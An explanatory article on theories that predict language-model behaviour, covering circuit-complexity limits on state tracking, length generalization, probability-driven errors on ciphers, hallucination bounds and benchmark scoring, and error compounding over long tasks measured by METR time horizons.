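The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. If a model says "yes" with a probability of 12 percent, the log-odds of "yes" are −2. If each cue adds 0.4 to the log-odds, five cues raise the probability to 50 percent, and ten raise it to 88 percent.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted the formula to 16 models in 12 settings, using 12,000 random prompts for each combination. On prompts left out of the fit, it explained a median of about 75 percent of the variance in the log-odds, with the middle 90 percent of results between 54 and 93 percent. Some versions of the formula have as many as 2,000 coefficients and could overfit the original prompts, but overfitting cannot explain accuracy on new ones.

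In a harder test, the formula often remained accurate for prompts whose predicted answers were much more extreme than any in the random sample. In one model, changing only the animals in the list could make either number 99 percent probable. Many cues also pushed other models in the same direction.

Low logit rank alone would not have predicted the additive formula. It implies that the log-odds depend linearly on a vector for the whole prompt, but that vector need not be a sum of contributions from the prompt's parts. The formula needs separately fitted coefficients for each combination of model and question, and in the worst cases it explained only about 30 percent of the variance. The reported fits cover only models forced to choose between two answers without reasoning first.

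## Predicting which computations transformers fail at

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires, can identify problems that a transformer could not solve with any weights. Researchers can therefore rule out some abilities without examining a trained network.

A transformer uses the same number of layers for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. When a model has to answer without writing out any reasoning first, its number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take.

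Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on bits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to running time on an ideal parallel computer. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially in that length. A gate may read any number of bits, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set value.

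William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith proved in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) that transformers with simplified attention stay within TC0, the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal extended the bound in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) to more realistic transformers, whose numbers have limited precision. An attention head computes a weighted average, which takes sums and a division, and threshold circuits can do both in a fixed depth. The number of layers does not depend on the prompt, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

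### Five cups and a ball

Suppose a ball starts under the second of five cups, and someone then makes four swaps.

| Cups swapped | Ball is now under cup |
|---|---|
| (start) | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 |

If the last swap had come first, the ball would have ended under cup 4. Because order matters, counting how often each swap occurs is not enough.

A faster way to track the cups is to combine the swaps in pairs. Each pair of consecutive swaps amounts to a single rearrangement of the cups, so one can work out all the pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows, though slowly, with the number of swaps, so no fixed number is enough for every length.

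A cleverer method might need only a fixed depth, but theorists doubt it. A theorem by David Barrington implies that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve using gates that each read only a few bits. Since TC0 lies inside NC1, a fixed-depth solution to the five-cup game would make the two classes equal. Fixed-depth circuits do exist for three or four cups, because those rearrangements break down into simpler steps that amount to counting.

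Allowing some errors does not seem to make the task easier. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers a set of 60 rearrangements and disguises a sequence of them by inserting a random rearrangement followed by its inverse between neighboring steps. The insertions cancel, so the disguised sequence still reveals the original answer, but each step looks random. Running a partly accurate circuit on many disguised copies in parallel and comparing the statistics of the answers gives a circuit that is right on every sequence and still has a fixed depth.

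Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, and such assumptions can fail. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard logic problems are. In response, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. He then raised it to 96 when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that this proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

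The bound also restricts real networks less than it seems to. If merging two rearrangements took three layers, a network with 96 layers could in principle follow 2^32 swaps, or about 4 billion. The theorem rules out a single network that is right at every length, but it doesn't give the length at which a particular network should fail. A commenter on Computational Complexity (2025) conceded that it is hard to match such limits to real systems, whose layer counts have grown.

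### Which predictions came first

The bound implies that a transformer answering immediately will fail on sufficiently long five-cup problems. It dates from 2021 and 2022, before most published experiments on rearranging five objects, so this was largely an advance prediction. However, researchers already knew that transformers struggled with some simpler formal tasks.

A second prediction is that writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. If the model writes down which cup holds the ball after every swap, it can work out each new line from the previous line and one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that the benefit depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, transformers gain little. If it grows in proportion to the length, they can follow any system with a finite number of states, including the cups. With a polynomial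 number of steps, they can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Most of this theory explains results that experiments had already found. By late 2021, researchers were training models to write out their calculations, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, became well known in early 2022. The detailed theorems followed in 2023. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló had shown in 2019 that a transformer with unlimited intermediate tokens can simulate any computation, but they assumed unlimited numerical precision and did not predict that prompting would help. The later theorems also showed how many intermediate tokens each kind of problem needs, which the prompting experiments alone could not have shown.

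The riskiest prediction was that Mamba, a popular modern recurrent network, would also have trouble with the cup game, even though it carries a state forward from one token to the next. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that Mamba, like the transformer, is confined to TC0. Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a separate number, and such multiplications give the same result in any order, unlike swaps. When the researchers trained networks on rearrangements of five objects, both Mamba and the transformer needed more layers as the sequences grew, while an older kind of recurrent network needed only one.

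The same analysis suggested a repair. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, multiplies its state at each step by a matrix that, apart from an overall scale factor, is

I − β k kᵀ

where k is a vector of length 1. Take two cups with the ball under the first, so that the state is (1, 0), and let k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2 the state becomes (0, 1), which is a swap. With β = 1 it becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the network no longer knows where the ball is. Allowing β to range up to 2 instead of 1 is enough, in theory, for a Gated DeltaNet to track any finite system.

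Theorists had also proved that linear recurrent networks limited to the smaller range cannot keep track of whether a count is even or odd. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained such networks on tasks that require this kind of counting, and the networks succeeded, contrary to the proof's prediction. The proof was correct, but it assumed exact arithmetic. Computers round their numbers, and the paper constructs a network that uses the rounding to alternate between two states.

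### What trained networks do instead of tracking

Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained language models to predict the final arrangement of a row of digits, such as 42135, after a list of moves. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) describes two methods the networks used internally instead of updating the row one move at a time. Some combined neighboring moves in a tree, much like the pairing method for the cups. Others first worked out whether the whole sequence amounted to an even or an odd number of exchanges, which eliminates half of the possible arrangements, and then combined the moves.

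The researchers identified the two methods by reading the predicted arrangement from the activations at different points, and by replacing some activations with incorrect ones to see how the answer changed. Models learned the plain tree method faster, and it worked better on long sequences. Li thinks networks that find a shortcut early in training later build it into their mechanisms, and that these networks generalize worse. The models were small and fine-tuned on artificial data, although size made little difference within the range the team tried.

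The theory allows methods like the tree, since they use depth to save time. But the TC0 bound doesn't imply that some networks will check for even and odd first, or that doing so will worsen their performance on longer sequences.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests a wider range of problems, with up to about 64,000 changes of state. It sorts the problems by the kind of update they involve, which is easiest to see in code.

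| Kind of update | Example | Small networks with recurrent layers, trained on the task | Commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value set once | let x = 4 | Extend fully to longer sequences | Good |
| A value overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | Extend fully | Good |
| A value changed using itself | x = x + 5 | Extend fully | Much worse on long sequences |
| Values exchanged | (x, y) = (y, x) | Extend only partly | Much worse on long sequences |

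Ordinary transformers trained on the same data could not learn the last kind even at the sequence lengths used in training, as one would expect from the bound. They also failed to extend the first kind to longer sequences, although theorists had proved that a transformer can express it. The theory explains neither this failure nor the recurrent networks' trouble with exchanges, which some of those networks can express.

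The commercial models' scores fell almost to zero on the hardest problems. The TC0 bound could explain this only for models that answered without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes down the state after every change has enough sequential steps for all four kinds of problem, so any failure by such a model would need another explanation, such as small errors that accumulate over thousands of lines.

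### Which skills extend to longer inputs

Developers can't train a network on inputs of every length, so it matters whether a skill learned on short inputs carries over to long ones. Theorists call this length generalization. The TC0 bound is little help in predicting it, because the bound limits what a transformer can compute, not what it will learn from short examples.

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer will tend to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. It leaves out operations that seemed hard for a transformer to learn, such as elaborate arithmetic on token positions.

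To copy a string in which no token appears twice, a short program can find the token it has just written in the original and output the next one, as an induction head does. If tokens repeat, the search finds several matches and the program fails. Transformers trained on short strings did generalize to longer strings much better when no tokens repeated. The conjecture also suggested how to change tasks so that transformers trained on short inputs would work on longer ones. Ordinary addition has no short RASP-L program, partly because carries run from right to left while the network writes from left to right. Adding markers that help the network line up the digits, and reversing the order of the answer, greatly improved performance on longer sums. These results are better evidence for the conjecture than the initial sorting of tasks, because the changes were chosen using the conjecture.

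The rule is imprecise because it doesn't specify how short a program must be, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Xinting Huang and colleagues made the rule more exact in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). They studied an idealized learner that chooses the simplest transformer consistent with all inputs up to some length. They proved that, for a certain class of tasks, this learner is also correct on all longer inputs once the training inputs are long enough. Writing a program for a task in a language called C-RASP, with some additions for position, is a convenient way to show that the task belongs to this class.

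C-RASP programs move information between positions only by counting. A program can decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros by counting both and comparing the totals, which works at any length. But C-RASP has no operation for checking whether a count is odd, so it cannot compute the parity of the number of ones. Huang's team trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The framework separated the tasks on which the transformers generalized to longer inputs from those on which they did not, though some results, including those on copying, were already known.

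Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, 2026) found a counterexample to the simpler form of the idea, that transformers find a task hard if C-RASP can't do it compactly. The task is to find an earlier copy of a token, look at its neighbor, find an earlier copy of that neighbor, and continue for several hops. They proved that C-RASP needs a program of exponential size for this, because it can't look up a token by its content. Small transformers still learned the task and generalized to longer inputs.

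### Expressing and learning

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do, using small networks and large language models. No theory fitted all the results, and each tended to fail on tasks that needed a feature of attention the theory left out. The table shows some of the results from the small networks.

| Task | Theories that call it hard | Theories that call it easy | What training produced |
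|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: are there more ones than zeros? | Those in which a head attends to a single position | TC0, C-RASP | Networks learned it and extended it to longer inputs |
| Parity: is the number of ones odd? | Those in which a head attends to a single position, in their circuit and logic forms | TC0 | Networks could not fit even the training data |
| Several lookups in a row | C-RASP | TC0 | Networks learned it and extended it |

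Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. Theorists usually prove that a task is easy by building a suitable network by hand, which gradient descent may never find. For TC0, "easy" means only that the bound does not exclude the task.

A theory can correctly predict that transformers will fail at a task but be wrong about why, and parity may be an example. Some theories predict this failure by assuming that the network cannot express parity. But a network that was only unable to handle long strings should still fit short ones. The trained networks could not fit their own training data, which suggests that the problem is in training.

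In 2024, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed that transformers have trouble learning parity because it is so sensitive to its input. Changing any bit of a string changes its parity, while changing a given bit of a random 101-bit string changes the majority only about 8 percent of the time. They argued that a transformer can compute a function as sensitive as parity only if its weights are set very precisely, and that gradient descent rarely finds such settings. Theirs was the only one of the seven theories that dealt with learning.

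Altabaa and colleagues found that the position encoding a network needs to generalize to longer inputs depends on the task, which current theory does not explain. Large pretrained models behaved differently from small networks trained on one task, so predictions about language models would also have to account for their training data.

### Multiplication and the reasoning models

Multiplication became a popular example of a task language models could not do. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. They argued that transformers solve problems with many steps that depend on earlier ones by matching fragments of calculations from their training data, and that they would do badly as the problems grew.

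The TC0 bound does not imply a permanent limit on multiplication by transformers, because threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber showed that performance depends heavily on the training method. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time until it gave the answer directly. It reached up to 99 percent accuracy on products of nine-digit numbers, while the same network with ordinary training failed beyond four digits.

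The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 avoid the bound because they write long calculations before they answer, so forecasts that assumed immediate answers did not apply to them. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers, and that an AI able to fill in and verify the informal proofs in his papers was a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP came later that month, both in a form that a computer can check. A long proof is a demanding test of combining many dependent steps. Fortnow has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that he still believes settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

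## Predicting errors from the probability of the text

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". GPT-4 correctly decoded at least half of the test sentences with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3 percent with any other shift. Complexity theory gives no reason to expect this difference, but 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common shifts on the web. People use 13 in online forums to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the cipher.

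In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective to predict where language models would make errors. A network lowers its loss by learning which text is probable, so they expected models to be more accurate on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and more accurate when the correct answer is probable text. They expected the probability of the input to have a smaller effect. They predicted all three effects even for tasks with exactly one right answer.

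### Otters and others

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to a product:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A trained network is rarely that certain. With a shift of 13, "otters" becomes "bggref" and "others" becomes "bguref". Suppose "bggref" appears in a sentence about collaboration, where "others" is 1,000 times as probable as "otters". If the network has learned the cipher well enough to treat "bggref" as 10,000 times as likely to be produced from "otters" as from "others", it will favor "otters" by 10 to 1. If it was trained less on the cipher and the ratio is only 100, it will favor "others" by 10 to 1.

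McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each of their ordinary sentences with a similar but implausible one. When decoding these sentences, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the plausible word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10 at all, and it often produced famous quotations instead. It decoded a sentence about a professor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

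The researchers tested 11 tasks. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Common or probable version | Accuracy | Rare or improbable version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Formula | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
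| Decoded text, shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Scrambled sentence | 13% |
| Reversed list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Scrambled sentence | 53% |
| Text to encode, shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence | 21% | Scrambled sentence | 11% |

Sorting numbers served as a control. Alphabetical order comes up in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order come up about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82 percent accuracy in one direction and 80 percent in the other.

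Other explanations fit less well. If the difficulty were counting along the alphabet, a shift of 2 would be easier than a shift of 3, but GPT-4 did better with 3. GPT-4 reads tokens instead of letters, but this is a less likely explanation because it spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 single-token words correctly. Anyone who judged GPT-4 as they would a person would also have expected it to manage a shift of 2 if it could manage 1 and 3. The prediction was therefore risky in Popper's sense, although McCoy and colleagues published it together with the results and predicted only the direction of each effect. They also had to estimate how common each task was from a public collection of web text, because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. By that estimate, 13 is by far the most common shift, but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.

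### The effect in reasoning models

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that improbable cases are harder for language models. Many of these cases have since become easy for reasoning models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable outputs to 92 percent for the most probable.

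The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent. Scores this high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words began with "i", o1 sorted them substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded improbable sentences better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. o1 used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right. For three of the five pairs of tasks, however, it used about the same number for the common and rare versions.

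Two papers suggest how the probability of the text can affect the reasoning. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, frequently questioned their own decoding because the result "does not make sense in English". Failures remained when the hidden text was nonsense words. *CipherBank* (2025) reports many errors in decoding names under two of its ciphers. Names are harder to guess from context than ordinary words, so these errors fit the theory, but those ciphers also caused many other reasoning failures.

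*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examines a related problem, in which reasoning conflicts with familiar associations. Some of its questions require a model to choose an action under everyday constraints. On one such test, the error rates were 3.6 percent for Gemini, 8.8 percent for GPT, 16.2 percent for Claude and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek. These results are weaker evidence for the theory of McCoy and colleagues, because the test does not compare probable and improbable answers to the same task.

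On this evidence, the effect has shrunk and now appears on harder problems and in longer reasoning. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1 and R1, and may decode all of these ciphers. If they do, their accuracy won't vary with the probability of the text, so testing the theory on them would require harder tasks or a count of reasoning tokens.

### Facts that appear only once

Language models also make plausible false statements, called hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model can hallucinate because it predicts text well, even if its training text contains no errors. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover arithmetic, whose rules a network can learn.

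Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of a person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the remaining text lacks that birthday. A new mention from the same source should therefore have about a 20 percent chance of giving a birthday that the training text lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

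The theorem also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala require something similar of whole statements: those that the model generates with a given probability should, on average, be equally common in real text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in real text are new, a calibrated model must also produce new ones about 20 percent of the time. Nothing in the training text reveals the right dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In general,

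hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − corrections

A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would make no mistakes. But it would never produce the new birthdays that make up 20 percent of real text, so its miscalibration would be 0.20 and the bound would be zero.

The corrections can be large. For a guarantee with 99 percent confidence, one of them is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the original bound useless. It works better for lunches, where the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones. A later version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reduces this correction to 2/364, or about 0.005. Its other correction depends on the number of mentions N:

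(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

This is 0.015 for 100 million mentions, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. For 10,000 mentions it is 0.90, and the bound is again uninformative.

The theorem does not explain every kind of hallucination. Invented references are among the most notorious, but book and article titles usually appear many times in a large training text, so the theorem does not imply that a model must invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may have another cause, such as the network's limited capacity.

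### Tests with controlled repetition

Hallucination was already well known in 2023, so the theorem explained it after the fact. But the theorem also implied that the hallucination rate should depend on how many facts appear only once in the training text, which researchers could test by controlling that text.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on facts about films. The models predict each item in a list (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to hallucinate much more often, but these models became less calibrated as the share rose, which lowers the minimum rate that the inequality allows. The hallucination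 rate rose as predicted, but Miao and Kearns did not strictly check whether the inequality held, and the strength of the relationship varied a great deal between models.

They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-small, a small transformer, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning reduced hallucination by about 40 percent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition. But in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current language models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 percent. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate but not necessarily the actual rate.

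### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error by comparing generation with classification. In the classification task, half of the statements are valid ones from real text and half are random plausible errors, and the goal is to tell them apart. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

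This classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a tenth of the errors, each of them has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates errors at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of real text, calibration implies that about a tenth of the model's own output also consists of statements with probabilities of 1/E or less. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because the V valid statements together can account for at most V/E of it. Each half of the test contributes half of the misclassification rate, so adding the two cases gives

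error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − miscalibration

For birthdays that never appeared in training, no classifier can do better than chance, so the misclassification rate is about 50 percent and the model's error rate is close to 100 percent.

Classification can also fail because a network is badly suited to a task. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted one. The inequality covers both cases, as well as prompts and training text that includes "I don't know". It does not depend on the model producing one token at a time, so it is separate from the claim that long outputs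 must go wrong. But the misclassification rate is harder to measure and control than the share of facts seen once, which makes the broader theory harder to test.

### Base models and finished products

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although the theorem's title suggests that it is always inevitable and others have argued so. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with them. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, also argues that language models can abstain when uncertain.

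Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. If making all the statements above the 1/E threshold slightly more or less probable would lower the loss, a flexible enough network should learn to do so. Consistent with this, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This evidence is indirect, because the theorem requires calibration over everything the model might state. That is very hard to measure, since each fact can be worded in so many ways.

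The bound may no longer apply once later training has broken calibration. If miscalibration in the birthday example rose to 0.3, the minimum would be below zero. The theorem therefore does not imply any particular rate of hallucination in finished chatbots, and cannot by itself explain why they still hallucinate.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the remaining hallucinations. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to favor models that guess.

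"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure would then expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from answering and should abstain. At 80 percent, it would expect 0.2 points and should answer.

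*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

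Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score for every model at every penalty. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

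This shows that a scoring rule can determine whether a useful method looks good or bad, but not that benchmarks caused the hallucinations in these models. To test that, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models under each scoring rule and compare them. Telling the models the penalty did not make them cautious enough. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

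## The argument that errors compound, and the half-life of long tasks

Kalai and colleagues' inequality holds however a model produces its text. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made an argument about errors that does depend on the method. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate text one token at a time. LeCun supposed that every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of good answers, and that nothing generated later can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then good with probability

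(1 − e)^n

For e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so only one answer in 23,000 would be good. Half of all answers would have failed by the 69th token.

| Error probability per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun accepted that training could make e smaller, but argued that only a non-autoregressive model could remove the problem. He titled his slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". According to PPC Land, he also told a seminar at New York University that large language models cannot be made factual and are not controllable. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) describes one alternative, a model that scores a whole answer at once and so is not stuck with a bad early token. But turning these scores into probabilities requires a sum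 over all possible answers, which is far too large to compute.

### Three premises

The formula is correct if e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet these conditions.

A constant e is doubtful because many tokens hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives key tokens one error rate and all other tokens another. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 key ones with an error rate of 0.01, and the rest have a rate of 0.00001, the whole answer is good 60 percent of the time. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

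The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose that a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, but has a 0.1 chance of correcting the mistake at each later token. The probability that the text is free of uncorrected mistakes then levels off at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91 percent, rather than continuing to fall as the answer gets longer.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models' error rates change over many steps. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the models only had to carry out the steps.

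Without reasoning first, all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. If they had stayed 99 percent accurate, 86 percent of runs would have been free of mistakes after 15 turns. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had fallen below 50 percent by then, because accuracy on each turn declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but wrong answers lowered their accuracy too. For the models tested, the error rate rose during the task and depended on earlier errors, and the results were worse than LeCun's formula implies.

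Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had taught them to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern of the earlier text. Another possible reason is that they worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

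The team also gave models many additions in a single turn and measured the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four additions when it had to answer immediately. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one unrepaired error in about 10,000 additions. Adding up a list is much simpler than most long tasks, but GPT-5 generates one token at a time, and LeCun had thought that generating text this way would prevent such results. The computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP by AI systems are further evidence against his argument, since one invalid step would have invalidated either proof.

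LeCun's defenders can answer that such systems no longer rely on token generation alone. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, attributes much of the recent improvement to code interpreters, verification and other software around the model. This is a fair point about proofs, because a proof checker lets the model recover from errors, a possibility the formula leaves out. The added software does not explain the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which came from written reasoning. A model with a checker attached is still autoregressive, so LeCun was wrong that developers would have to abandon the design. His defenders can still say that some errors go uncorrected. If these occur at a constant rate, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, but much more slowly.

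### A half-life for tasks

Measurements from METR offer a way to test that weaker claim. METR gives AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) many tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

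LeCun's formula is compatible with this growth. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that every step succeeds falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Horizons can therefore keep doubling while the gains in accuracy per step shrink, as Sinha and colleagues point out.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50 percent horizon h is the half-life:

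P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the task length for 80 percent success, set the right-hand side to 0.8 and take logarithms:

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 h

As a rough check, three stretches of work with an 80 percent chance each give 0.8³ = 0.512, or about one half.

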